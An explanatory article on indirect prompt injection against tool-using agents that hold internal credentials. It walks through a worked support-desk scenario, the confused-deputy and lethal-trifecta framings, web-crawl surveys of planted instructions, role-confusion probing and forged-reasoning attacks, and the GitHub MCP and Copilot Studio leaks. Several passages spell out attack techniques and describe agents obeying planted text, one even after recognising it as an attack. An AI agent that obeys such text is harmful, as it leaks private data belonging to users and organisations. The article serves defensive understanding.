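# Prompt injection as a way to leak data from internal APIs and cross trust boundaries in agent systems

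## Agents, tools, permissions and trust boundaries

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, which can follow instructions written in ordinary language. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's. In a chatbot that only answers questions, the damage is mostly limited to what the chatbot displays. An agent can do much more damage because it runs a language model in a loop, letting the model call tools such as a database search or an email sender and read their results. Many agents hold credentials for internal systems and also read text that outsiders can write. An attacker who controls that text can try to make the agent use its credentials on the attacker's behalf.

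### One turn of the loop

In this example, an online furniture shop runs an agent on its support desk. The agent has one tool that reads customers' tickets, another that looks up a customer's record (address, order history, notes from staff) and a third that sends email from the shop's address. Nora works the desk and gives the agent its tasks. Anyone can submit a ticket through a public web form, including Mallory, an attacker. Mallory has no login at the shop and cannot open customer records herself.

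Nora types a request to answer the newest ticket. The application around the model combines the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool and Nora's request into a single text, the context window. The model reads this text and outputs a tool call, a short structured message containing the name of the ticket-reading tool and the ticket number. No other system has acted yet. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* explains that the model "never runs anything on its own" and that other code, on the developer's servers or on Anthropic's, carries out the tool call.

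In the shop, that other code takes the tool call, attaches a stored credential for the ticket system, sends the query and retrieves the ticket. It then adds the ticket to the end of the context window and runs the model again. OpenAI's guide to *function calling* likewise has the developer send the tool definitions, the original prompt, the model's tool call and the tool's output back to the model together. The model then outputs a call for the customer's record, later one for an email, and finally a message telling Nora that the ticket is closed.

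The model doesn't need to see a password or key. The software holds the credential and attaches it to any well-formed call to a permitted tool, so anyone who steers the model's output can use the credential without stealing it. The model's only information about the job is the text in its context window. Once the agent has fetched a ticket from Mallory, that text includes her words along with the developer's instructions and Nora's request.

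### Whose permissions the agent uses

An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests that one program accepts from another. An internal API is intended only for an organisation's own software and staff, and the shop keeps its customer records behind one. Linking a model to such systems is an ordinary use of tool calling. Microsoft's developer training unit *Use the functions tool* recommends tool calling for databases and business workflows.

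The records API requires a credential with every request, and the shop's developers choose which kind the agent uses. They can give it a user token, a string of characters that the API accepts as proof that Nora has signed in. The API then applies Nora's permissions to the agent's requests, so the agent can see only customers in her region if that is all she may see.

Or they can give the agent a service account, an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person. An administrator sets its rights once, and because the same agent serves the whole desk, those rights tend to cover everything anybody on the desk might need. The API cannot distinguish Nora's requests from her manager's or a trainee's unless the application passes on the user's identity and something checks it. Either way, the agent works with delegated authority, meaning that its rights come only from the credentials of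 a user or a service account.

A trust boundary is a line in a system where data or requests need checking before they cross, because the two sides have different rights. One separates the public from the shop's customer records. The shop enforces this boundary on people, so Mallory is stopped at the login page. But her tickets legitimately cross it every day, because the desk's job is to read them.

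Before the agent was introduced, Nora, who works in customer support, could read a ticket that asked for another customer's address and refuse. Con artists have sometimes fooled support staff, but Nora's judgment was part of the trust boundary, and nobody had written it into the software. The records API lets her open two hundred records in a morning, because she sometimes needs to, and it has no rule about where the contents go afterwards. An agent with her token passes every check that she passes, and whether it refuses what she would refuse depends on the model. A user token limits a theft to what Nora can see, which may be far less than a service account can see, but neither credential identifies who originated the request.

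### Direct and indirect injection

The name "prompt injection" caught on in September 2022. Riley Goodside had posted experiments in which he told OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to ignore the translation and output a taunt, which the model did even after he added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain such tricks. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) argued in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* that this was a security hole in any product built on the model, and proposed the name.

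Others had discovered the flaw and used the phrase before him. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) records that the company reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May. Willison (2025) credits the term to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who used it ten days later.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A vulnerable program builds a database command by pasting in a username, and the attacker supplies a "username" that contains a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the username to the database separately, so that the database never runs the username as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but in April 2023 he added a note to his post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if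 not impossible, on the current architecture.

In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro measured how often prompt injection succeeded in November 2022. They took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page and, acting as a hostile user, tried to make GPT-3 either print a sentence of their choice or reveal the application's instructions. Attempts succeeded at most 58.6% of the time for a hostile sentence, 70% for a harmless one and 23.6% for the instructions. The 58.6% came from the newest of the five GPT-3 versions they compared; the least susceptible version printed the hostile sentence in only 13.8% of attempts. These models are too old to indicate current rates, but the comparison was an early sign that a more capable model could be easier to hijack.

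All of these attackers typed into the application themselves, so their attacks are direct prompt injection. They could get an embarrassing output or see the developer's prompt, and a developer might reasonably not worry about either. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) uses a separate term, jailbreaking, for directly tricking a model into output that embarrasses its maker. Willison complains that developers who confuse this with prompt injection dismiss prompt injection as irrelevant to them.

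Indirect prompt injection is harder to dismiss because the user is innocent. The attacker places the text in content that the agent reads while working. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and showed the attack working on a commercial product, Bing Chat in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser. Bing Chat could read and summarise the open web page, and instructions on the page steered the model even when the researchers had made the text invisible to the human reader. The researchers ran further attacks on test applications that they had built on GPT-4. The attacker never needed access to the victim's session, only to something that the model would later read. The paper also describes, as a possibility, an assistant that follows instructions in an incoming email, reads its owner's personal data and sends messages as instructed.

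Nora and Mallory are in the same position, with a ticket instead of the email. Researchers at the security company Cato have since demonstrated a very similar attack against software from Atlassian, which makes ticketing systems. According to Willison, an outsider files a support ticket, an employee runs an AI action on it, and the AI acts on the planted text with internal privileges.

### The confused deputy

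Computer security had a name for this kind of failure long before language models. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there was stored in a system directory called SYSX, and users could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language, and the staff had given it permission to write to files in SYSX so that it could save these statistics.

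The billing file was also in SYSX. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in SYSX, so the operating system allowed it, and the company lost its billing information.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. Barring the compiler from writing outside the user's own directory would block writes that users have good reasons to want. Barring it from SYSX entirely would block people who have legitimate access there. A list of forbidden files would need updating every time somebody added a sensitive file. Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources", the user who started it and the licence, and cannot mark which one it is using for a given file.

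Tymshare patched the system so that a program could switch between its two authorities, but soon found programs that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and permit the holder to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without a capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one.

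The shop's agent is a deputy of this kind. The shop gives it the right to read customer records, but it chooses which records to read partly based on tickets written by strangers. If a ticket leads it to request the wrong customer's records, the records API accepts the request because the program making it has valid permission, just as Tymshare's operating system did.

The agent is harder to secure than the compiler for two reasons. Separate parts of the compiler's code wrote its statistics and its debugging output, so a programmer could mark which authority each part should use. An agent's tool calls all come from one model working from one context window, and an ordinary tool call doesn't show whether Nora's request or Mallory's ticket led to it. Mallory can also write a whole set of instructions, whereas the Tymshare user controlled only a file name.

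### The lethal trifecta

A confused deputy can do damage without leaking anything, as it did with Tymshare's billing data. An agent can leak data when it has what Willison (2025) calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can write, and the ability to communicate with the outside. The shop's agent has all three, through the customer records, the tickets and the email tool.

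The theft fails if any one of these is missing. If the agent read only text from the shop's own staff, Mallory could not give it instructions. Without access to the records, the agent would have little worth stealing, and without an outward channel, it could not send them to her. This test covers only theft. If the agent reads tickets and can cancel orders, Mallory could still use it to harm Nora's business without any outward channel.

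Outward communication is the easiest of the three to overlook. An exfiltration channel is any path by which data the agent has read reaches a place the attacker can read. Email is the most obvious channel, but Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request can also serve as one, even if it only loads an image or offers the user a link to click.

A single tool set can also supply the whole trifecta. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes an attack that Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner found in GitHub's official server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. The server let an agent read bug reports that strangers had filed on public projects, open the user's private projects and publish changes.

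Willison's essay lists seventeen products and features found to have leaked data this way, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the exfiltration channel rather than changing the model. Researchers found most of these leaks, so the list shows how widespread the weakness was, not how often criminals had exploited it. In September 2025 Willison told *The Economist* that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars this way.

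Willison advises users who combine tools to avoid having all three capabilities together, since nobody can promise that a model will ignore every planted instruction. Anthropic, at least, has grown more confident. In August 2026 it published a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its recent models in its coding agent's "auto mode". Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic suggested "defeating the lethal trifecta" as a better title for the announcement. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and he described an attack through a malicious software package that he was not sure any version of auto mode could stop.

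### The stages of an attack

Greshake and colleagues outlined most of the stages of an attack, and their outline fits the shop with little adjustment. In the first stage, entry, Mallory fills in the web form, and her text reaches the context window when Nora asks the agent to deal with the ticket. In the second, obedience, the model treats that text as instructions because of how language models process their input. In the third, access, the model outputs calls for other customers' records, the software attaches the shop's credential, and the records API returns them. In the fourth, exit, the agent emails the records to an address Mallory controls. In the last, spread, the agent copies the planted text into a message, a shared memory or a note on the ticket, where another agent, or the same one in a later session, will read it. Greshake and colleagues compared such text to a computer worm.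 An agent that can write where other agents read can spread the text without having opened a single record.

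## How an attacker's text reaches the agent and why the model obeys it

Mallory's ticket to the furniture shop is only one way for planted text to reach an agent. Other routes differ in who can write the text and what makes the agent read it.

### Who can write where the agent reads

Some routes are open to anyone. A web page enters the context window when a user asks for a summary of it, or when the agent opens it from search results. An email enters when the user asks what is in the inbox, or when the application runs the agent on each message as it arrives. Bug reports on a public software project enter when a developer tells the agent to work through the open ones, as in the GitHub attack that Willison described. Web forms like the shop's are also open to anyone. Mallory needs only the form's address, and she can try as often as she likes.

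The victim doesn't always have to do anything. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that an attack through the data sources of Google's office suite may be possible "without any input directly from the user". Researchers call an attack zero-click if it needs no action by the victim beyond ordinary use of the assistant. An agent that processes every incoming email is an obvious target for such attacks.

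Outsiders can also reach the agent through material that someone inside has shared with them or accepted from them. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists documents and calendar invitations alongside emails as places where attackers can hide instructions. If the shop's buyer shares an editable spreadsheet with a timber supplier, the supplier can write in it, and the buyer's agent reads it when she asks about next month's prices. An outsider can also send a calendar invitation, and the agent reads its title and description when the user asks what is on today. Whether the user has to accept the invitation first depends on the calendar's settings. If the calendar accepts entries from any sender, this route is as open as email.

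The third group of writers already has a login. A temporary worker in the shop's warehouse may be able to add a delivery note to a ticket but not to open customer records. The ticket-reading tool returns the whole ticket, including the note, so when a manager's agent reads it, the temp's text enters the context window of a model whose tool calls carry the manager's permissions. The login page stops Mallory but not the temp, who has signed in properly and written in a field that the job requires.

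Text also moves between these groups. If Nora pastes a customer's email into an internal ticket, the outsider's words are now in a field that only staff can edit, and an agent that trusts internal fields will trust them. Tool suppliers can also get text to the model, because tool descriptions are part of the context window.

### Getting past retrieval

When Nora names a ticket, the agent fetches it, including Mallory's text, without having to choose among other documents. Many assistants instead answer from a store of documents far too large for the context window, so the application has to choose what the model reads.

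A common way of choosing starts long before anybody asks a question. The application cuts each document into passages and uses a small model to turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that passages about similar things get similar lists. When a question comes in, the application computes its embedding in the same way and compares it with the stored ones, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

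similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the embedding of the question and d is the embedding of a passage. The application sorts the passages by this score and puts only the best few, perhaps five, into the model's context window.

A planted passage therefore has to be in the store and outscore nearly all the genuine passages on a question that somebody will ask. Mallory can't see the questions, but she can guess that staff at a furniture shop ask about returns and late deliveries. If her document is cut so that her instruction falls into a different passage from the text that matches the question, the instruction has to score high enough without that text, and an instruction to an agent doesn't read much like a returns policy. Web search is similar, since a page ranked two-hundredth will rarely reach an agent.

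Experiments that put the planted text directly in the model's context window skip this step, so their success rates overstate the chance that an attack through a document store works from start to finish. They overstate it much less for an attack through a support ticket or a new email.

### Planted text on the public web

The public web is the only route that researchers can easily search. Three groups reported on it in spring 2026, using different methods and getting somewhat different results.

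In April Google published *AI threats in the wild*, which describes a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion pages each month. The researchers first looked for well-known phrases, such as those that tell a model to ignore its instructions. Most matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Google's model Gemini then classified each suspicious text by its intent and by whether it was out of place on its page, and people reviewed the results.

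Much of what remained was pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, and notices meant to keep AI agents out. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. Google found a few instructions aimed at stealing data, but they were crude, and the one example it reproduces was a site owner's experiment. It did not find significant use of the more advanced theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between the snapshots of November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from a very small base.

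In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), with Giancarlo Pellegrino, searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot, 1.2 billion addresses, for 3,963 telltale phrases. They checked the 27,860 matches, partly in groups and partly one by one, and found that 12,075 were genuine instructions to a machine. These were on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387.

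Only 13 of the 15,387 tried to extract data. Nine of those asked for the application's standing instructions and four for other secrets. The largest category, with 8,894, tried to make the model produce garbage or otherwise disrupt its work. Another 4,093 asserted copyright or told machines to leave personal information alone, and 3,096 tried to expose automated visitors, for instance by asking any AI to include a particular word in its answer. (One instruction can belong to several categories.)

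Khodayari and colleagues also worked out who had written the instructions. In the Common Crawl data, 80.6% came from the site's own operator and 17.6% from people whose material the site hosts, such as employers posting job advertisements. Only 1.8%, or 220 instructions, came from comments and other contributions by ordinary users. Of the pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection at that time.

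*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March by Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives a more alarming picture. It uses the company's own monitoring data and describes thirteen cases. In one, a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount contained 24 separate attempts to get an AI ad checker to approve it. Other attackers tried to make an agent pay $5,000 into their account, buy running shoes, or delete a database. Text in one site's footer was meant to get company information out of any agent that read it.

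Unit 42 classed 14.2% of the intents it saw as data destruction. The nearest category in Khodayari and colleagues' survey, commands aimed at databases or operating systems, has 157 entries, about 1%. Visible text was Unit 42's most common delivery method, at 37.8%, whereas Khodayari and colleagues classed about 87% of their instructions as invisible to a human visitor. Part of that gap arises because about half of the academic survey's instructions were in HTTP headers, which a server sends ahead of a page and a browser never displays. Unit 42 doesn't include headers among the delivery methods it describes. Unit 42 is also part of a company that sells protection against malicious pages, and it gives percentages without the number of pages behind them. The academic survey is therefore the better guide to how common each kind of injection is on the web at large.

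Neither source measures how often thieves attack agents that hold credentials. Support tickets, private emails, calendars and shared documents don't appear in a public crawl, and someone who wants one company's customer records has little reason to post the attack publicly. A site can also show its planted text only to AI agents and an innocent page to everyone else. Both Google and Khodayari's group searched for known phrases, so they missed new wordings, and Khodayari and colleagues call their figures a lower bound. The 13 attempts at data theft they found are good evidence that such attempts are rare on open web pages, but hardly any evidence about how often they reach an inbox like Nora's.

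Unit 42 graded its cases by the attacker's intent rather than the actual harm. It knew of no confirmed success against a working ad-checking system in the advertisement case.

### From the page to the model

Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the instructions they had found and tested whether models follow them. They asked 13 models to summarise the page each instruction came from. Each model received four versions of the page, which imitate common ways applications prepare a page for a model, making 5,200 runs in all.

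| Version of the page given to the model | Runs in which the model followed the planted instruction | Runs that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with all formatting removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as the browser builds it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML, the page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The researchers attribute the higher rate for plain text to the loss of formatting that marks a sentence as part of a comment or an element the browser hides. Once the application strips that formatting, the sentence looks like any other on the page. The low rates for HTML and raw responses are weak evidence that those formats are safer, because those versions are long and often overflowed a model's context window before it could answer.

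Smaller models were the most susceptible and followed 8% of the plain-text instructions. Closed commercial models followed 0.6% across all versions and pointed out the injection in 25.1% of runs. But in six runs a model identified the planted instruction as an attack and carried it out anyway.

These rates are low partly because the instructions are poor attacks. Most are fixed strings on websites, aimed at no particular system. The models only had to write a summary and had no tools to call, so the test measures how readily they follow careless instructions. More recent work shows that an attacker who studies how models treat text can do much better.

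### Role markers are more tokens

A language model reads its context window as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software inserts markers to show where each part begins and what role it has: the developer's standing instructions (the system role), the user's request, the model's own reasoning, its replies, and the results of tool calls. Developers intend the standing instructions to take priority over the user's, and they intend the model to use tool results as information without obeying instructions in them.

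The markers are also tokens. An outsider usually can't insert a genuine one, because the software controls them, but the model computes its next token from the whole sequence, including both the markers and the text around them. There is no equivalent of a parameterised query to keep Mallory's ticket separate from the instructions, so the model must have learned in training not to treat text after a tool marker as instructions.

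Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that roles began as a formatting trick. Early language models continued whatever text they were given, so they might follow a question about one sum with a question about another. People got answers by typing "User" and "Assistant" in front of the lines, as in a play. Developers later replaced those labels with special tokens and used them for more and more purposes, until they became part of the whole system's security.

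Ye and colleagues describe two ways a model could withstand an injection. It could identify the text as coming from a tool and treat it as data whatever its wording, or it could recognise a familiar kind of attack from many examples in training, which protects it only against similar attacks. They hypothesise that current models mostly do the second, because they don't reliably track where text came from. The models infer a text's role largely from how it sounds, so planted text that sounds like the user gets some of the user's authority. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion.

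### Measuring the role a model assigns to text

A successful attack can't confirm the hypothesis on its own, because the model might have correctly identified the command as text from a web page and followed it anyway. Ye and colleagues therefore needed a way to measure which role the model assigned to the text before it acted.

As a model processes a token, it produces a long list of numbers at each of its layers, the token's hidden state. Ye and colleagues took ordinary web text that contained no conversation and put the same passages inside the markers of each of the five roles. They ran these through a model and trained a simple linear classifier, a probe, to tell from a token's hidden state which markers surrounded it. Since the words were identical in all five versions, the probe could learn only the difference that the markers made. For a token t with hidden state hₜ, it gives a probability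 for each role, such as

Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ)

The researchers then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning. With the correct markers, the probe gave the reasoning text an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. With all markers removed, the figure was still 83%. When the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user markers, which labeled every word as the user's, the probe again gave the reasoning text an 85% probability of being reasoning and only a 2% probability of being user text. The probe was trained purely on markers but responded to style, which suggests that the model represents markers and style in much the same way.

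Agents can receive a tool result that contains a command written like a user's. Ye and colleagues tested this case with 200 real conversations and four open-weight models. When they placed users' text inside tool markers, it still scored between 76% and 88% for the user role and never above 20% for the tool role.

### One hundred web pages and a shell

In the agent test, Ye and colleagues gave OpenAI models a shell, which runs commands on a computer, and a workspace containing a file of secrets, then asked them to summarise a web page. The researchers had hidden a command in each of 100 Wikipedia pages to find the file and upload it to an outside server, worded as if the user had written it. In a second set of the same pages, they followed the command with a paragraph that imitated the model's reasoning and concluded that the upload was allowed. They call this addition *CoT Forgery*, after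 "chain of thought", the usual name for a model's written reasoning.

The command alone succeeded on 0–2% of the pages with every model except the smallest open one, gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded on 26%. Adding the imitated reasoning raised the rates to between 56% and 70%. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged each run and counted an attempted upload as a success whether or not the file arrived. The tested models are OpenAI models from 2025, and Ye and colleagues expect further training to teach models to spot this trick, so the rates are better evidence about the mechanism than about the newest agents.

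In the transcript the paper reproduces, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page. The agent noted that uploading secrets was not permitted, then read the forged paragraph and went ahead. The command was in a part of the page's source code that browsers don't display. This gave the agents the same clue that seemed to help models in Khodayari and colleagues' test, but the attack was stronger and still succeeded.

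The forged paragraph claimed that a policy allowed the upload, but the quality of that reason seems to have mattered far less than whether the text sounded like the model. Ye and colleagues tested this in a chat setting, using 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. Forged reasoning that gave absurd reasons, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 63% for plausible reasons. Rewriting the forged reasoning in ordinary prose, with the same argument, cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. The probe's score for the reasoning role also fell, from 79% for the forged text to 29% for the rewritten version. The model's genuine reasoning scored 68%.

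That experiment tested imitated reasoning, which few attackers on the web use yet. Ye and colleagues also tested ordinary injections, writing 212 framings around one fixed command to upload a file. Some framings stated that the text came from the user, and others imitated the role markers of other models. Across 1,000 attempts, the researchers measured how strongly the probe classified the command itself as user text before the model began its response. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest scores and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

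However, a framing can influence a model in several ways at once. One that makes a command look like the user's may also make it look more urgent or more like a normal part of the job. The researchers found that the score still predicted success among framings that all claimed to come from the user, which weakens the case that these other effects explain the result but doesn't rule it out.

### Suspicion and its costs

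Role confusion explains why an attack can work when a web page merely claims to speak for the user, and why a model can identify an attack and still comply. It also offers a reason for the older finding that standing instructions lose force as they get longer. In Ye and colleagues' measurements, the further text was from the start of the context window, the less it resembled standing instructions to the model, and adding extra system markers made no difference.

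It fits less well with the agent test's starting point. The larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, was among the four whose probes classified user-style text in a tool result as the user's. Yet it hardly ever obeyed the plain planted command. If the model takes the command for Nora's, something else must be stopping it from obeying. Ye and colleagues attribute the resistance to memorised attack patterns, but a general reluctance to upload secret files, whoever asks, would produce the same result. The probe predicts which attacks are more likely to succeed, but not when a model will be suspicious enough to refuse a command it mistakes for the user's.

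If Ye and colleagues are right, relying on suspicion has drawbacks. A model trained to treat commands to upload files as suspect will sometimes refuse when Nora wants a file uploaded. A model trained to treat text resembling its own reasoning as suspect must treat its actual reasoning the same way. The defence also has to be extended for every new wording, whereas a model that reliably identified roles could ignore a command in a tool result however it was worded.

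The evidence so far covers a narrow range of models. Ye and colleagues' probes require access to a model's hidden states, and they used them on four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It is not yet known whether the largest commercial models represent roles in the same way. Forged reasoning also worked on three models from developers other than OpenAI, in 74% to 92% of attempts, so the weakness is not limited to OpenAI's training.

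Some injections don't depend on role confusion. Suppose Mallory's ticket contains no commands but falsely states that a customer's email address has changed. An agent that correctly treats the ticket as data may still use the new address. Tickets also often contain legitimate requests, such as for a refund or a copy of an invoice, and the shop wants its agent to act on many of them. Even a model that always knew the words were Mallory's would have to decide which requests she was entitled to make.

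## How a hijacked agent reads data from internal APIs

If the model treats Mallory's ticket as instructions, the agent can call the shop's records API for her, and she doesn't need to know where the API is. How much data she can take depends mostly on what the agent is allowed to read.

### The exposure set

Let A be the set of records that the attacker may already read, and G the set that the agent may read during the session. A successful hijack exposes

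E = G \ A

which means every record that is in G but not in A. Records in A don't count, because the attacker could have opened them without the agent.

Suppose the shop holds 40,000 customer records, 6,000 of them for customers in Nora's region. Mallory has no login, so A is empty. A single ticket puts all 40,000 records at risk if the agent uses a service account that can read every record, but only 6,000 if it uses Nora's token.

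Now suppose the shop gives its customers accounts, and the agent handles each ticket with the token of the customer who sent it. Mallory signs up and sends a ticket. The agent working on it can read only her record, which she can already read herself, so E is empty and she gains nothing even if the model follows all her instructions.

This works only because the person who wrote the text also owns the token. Another customer, Omar, asks the agent whether a sofa is comfortable, and the agent reads the product's reviews, one of which is Mallory's. The agent is now using Omar's token, and Mallory may not read Omar's record, so E contains one record. (Subtracting the counts would give one minus one, which is the wrong answer. It matters which records are in each set.)

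| Credential the agent uses | Agent may read (G) | Mallory may read (A) | Exposed (G minus A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service account | 40,000 records | None | 40,000 |
| Nora's token | 6,000 records | None | 6,000 |
| Mallory's customer token | Mallory's record | Mallory's record | 0 |
| Omar's customer token | Omar's record | Mallory's record | 1 |

The same calculation applies to the fields inside a record. Even a service account that could open only Mallory's record would expose any staff notes about her that the shop hides from customers.

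The developer's written instructions don't change G. An instruction to open only the record of the customer who wrote in may change what the model usually does, but the API doesn't receive it and will return any record the credential allows.

### Finding out what the agent can do

An attacker can write a better injection if she knows the agent's tools. She can often learn about them by asking the agent, since the tool descriptions are in its context window.

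The security company Zenity got such a list by email. In October 2024, Microsoft released a video of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for making agents without programming. When a request arrived in a certain inbox, the agent looked up the customer's earlier projects and forwarded the request to a suitable consultant, with no person involved. Zenity's *AgentFlayer* (2025) describes an attack on a simplified copy of this agent, which had a file showing which employee handles which account and tools for fetching records from the customer database Salesforce and sending email.

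Zenity's researchers wrote to the inbox as strangers. Their first message got the agent to reply with the name of its file, and a slightly altered second message got it to list its tools. The list included UniversalSearchTool, which Copilot Studio agents use internally to search their files and which Zenity had not added itself.

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a travel-booking agent on the same platform that wouldn't name its tools when the researchers asked directly. When they reworded the question to look like part of the agent's own instructions, the agent listed every action with a description. Ye and colleagues tested this kind of disguise, but Tenable didn't measure how often it works.

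Keeping the tool list secret would not help much, because an attacker can describe what she wants in ordinary words and let the model choose which tools to call. The attack on GitHub's MCP server worked this way. That server's tools are also public, since GitHub publishes its code.

### Extra tools and changed arguments

A tool call has two parts, and an attacker can interfere with either. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, write the call as

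c = (f, args)

where f is the tool and args are the values that go with it, such as a customer number or an email address. They then sort attackers by whether the malicious task needs any tool that the user's own task doesn't. In a control-flow hijack it does: Nora asks for a summary of her email, and the agent makes a payment. In a data-flow hijack, the attacker gets by with the tools that the job already requires and changes their arguments.

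When Nora asks the agent to answer the newest ticket, it normally makes three calls. It reads ticket 912, fetches the record of the sender, customer 3071, and emails them an answer. If the agent also had a tool that exports the whole customer list as a spreadsheet, Mallory's ticket could get it to run the export. That would be a control-flow hijack, which the shop can prevent by removing the export tool from an agent that only answers tickets.

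But Mallory doesn't need the export tool. Her ticket can lead the agent to fetch customer 3072's record and email it to her. Reading tickets, fetching records and sending emails are all part of the agent's normal work, so removing any of those three tools would stop Nora's work along with the attack. He et al. conclude that data-flow attacks are generally harder to defend against, because shortening the tool list doesn't help when the attacker and the user need the same tools.

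The shop could check the arguments instead, if its software knew the right ones. But Nora never typed a customer number, and the agent worked it out from a ticket that Mallory wrote. A useful check would have to get the number from a source Mallory can't change, such as the login used to file the ticket.

Sometimes there is no correct argument to check against. In an example from He and colleagues, a user tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit, so the attacker only has to add an item. The researchers exclude such cases from what their defence tries to stop, because the user has authorised the agent to do what the file says.

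Tenable's travel agent shows how a limit on tools can fail. The researchers filled a file with invented customers and card details and gave the agent an action called "get item", which fetches one reservation by its number. They chose it over "get items" so that a customer could view only one reservation at a time. When they asked for reservations 23 to 25, the agent ran "get item" repeatedly and returned the card details for all three. The limit applied to each call, but nothing limited the number of calls or checked whose reservations they were.

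The action for editing a reservation had the same weakness. Tenable intended it for changes such as new dates or extra guests, but it could also write to the price field, and the researchers cut the price from $1,000 to $0. These attacks were direct because the researchers typed to the agent as customers, but a planted document could also contain instructions to make the same calls.

### From a public bug report to private code

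In May 2025, Milanta and Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs published an attack on GitHub's MCP server that begins with text anyone could post. In their demonstration, a user has connected the server to his GitHub account and runs it from Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application. The account contains repositories, which store a project's files and their history. One is public and holds a simple Pac-Man game, and several others are private.

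In the planted issue, a bug report on the public project, the attacker praised the game and complained that its author deserved more recognition. The attacker therefore asked for a section about the author in the project's introductory file and a list of all the other repositories he was working on. According to Willison, the attacker also claimed that the author didn't care about privacy.

The user then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent went through the list, reached the planted one and used the server to fetch the contents of the private repositories. heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* (2025) explains that this worked because the server acts with the user's account and can read whatever he can. The agent then put what it found into a pull request, a proposed change to the project's files, on the public repository, where anyone could read the name of a private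 project, the user's plan to move to South America and his salary.

In this case A is everything public on GitHub and G includes everything in the user's account, so E is his private repositories. His question was about a public project, but that didn't narrow G.

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call, but Milanta and Beurer-Kellner note that many users switch to "Always Allow" and stop watching. Users who keep the prompts on still have to read them closely, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* (2025) points out that this becomes a burden when the agent makes many calls.

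The user's request determines whether this counts as a control-flow or a data-flow hijack. If the user only asks which issues are open, the attack is a control-flow hijack, because reading private files and opening a pull request require extra tools. In DevClass's example, the developer also asks the agent to fix the issues. That task already requires reading files and opening pull requests, so the attack is a data-flow hijack that only has to change the repository name in the arguments. Removing those tools would protect the first user, but it would also prevent the agent from fixing issues for the developer.

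Milanta and Beurer-Kellner therefore propose a rule that checks the arguments of each call. Once the agent has used one repository, the rule blocks every call that names a different one for the rest of the session. After reading the planted issue, the agent can reach only the public project, so E is empty. The rule also blocks legitimate jobs that span two repositories. Invariant sells the software that enforces it. The researchers say the server's code contains no flaw and that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching it.

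GitHub still strengthened the server. In August, GitHub (2025) began scanning what agents send to public repositories and blocking calls that contain passwords or similar secrets. In December, GitHub (2025) made the server remove invisible characters and hidden formatting from issues by default. Probably neither change would have stopped Invariant's demonstration, because the planted issue was written in plain visible text and a salary doesn't resemble the secrets the scan looks for.

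The December release also added an optional "lockdown mode", which would have stopped this attack. In this mode, the server withholds issues and comments on public repositories unless their author has permission to change the project's files. The agent can still read the same private repositories, but the stranger's text never reaches it. This is a considerable drawback for public projects, which have good reason to accept bug reports from strangers. DevClass had called an earlier proposal for such a filter "interesting but crude".

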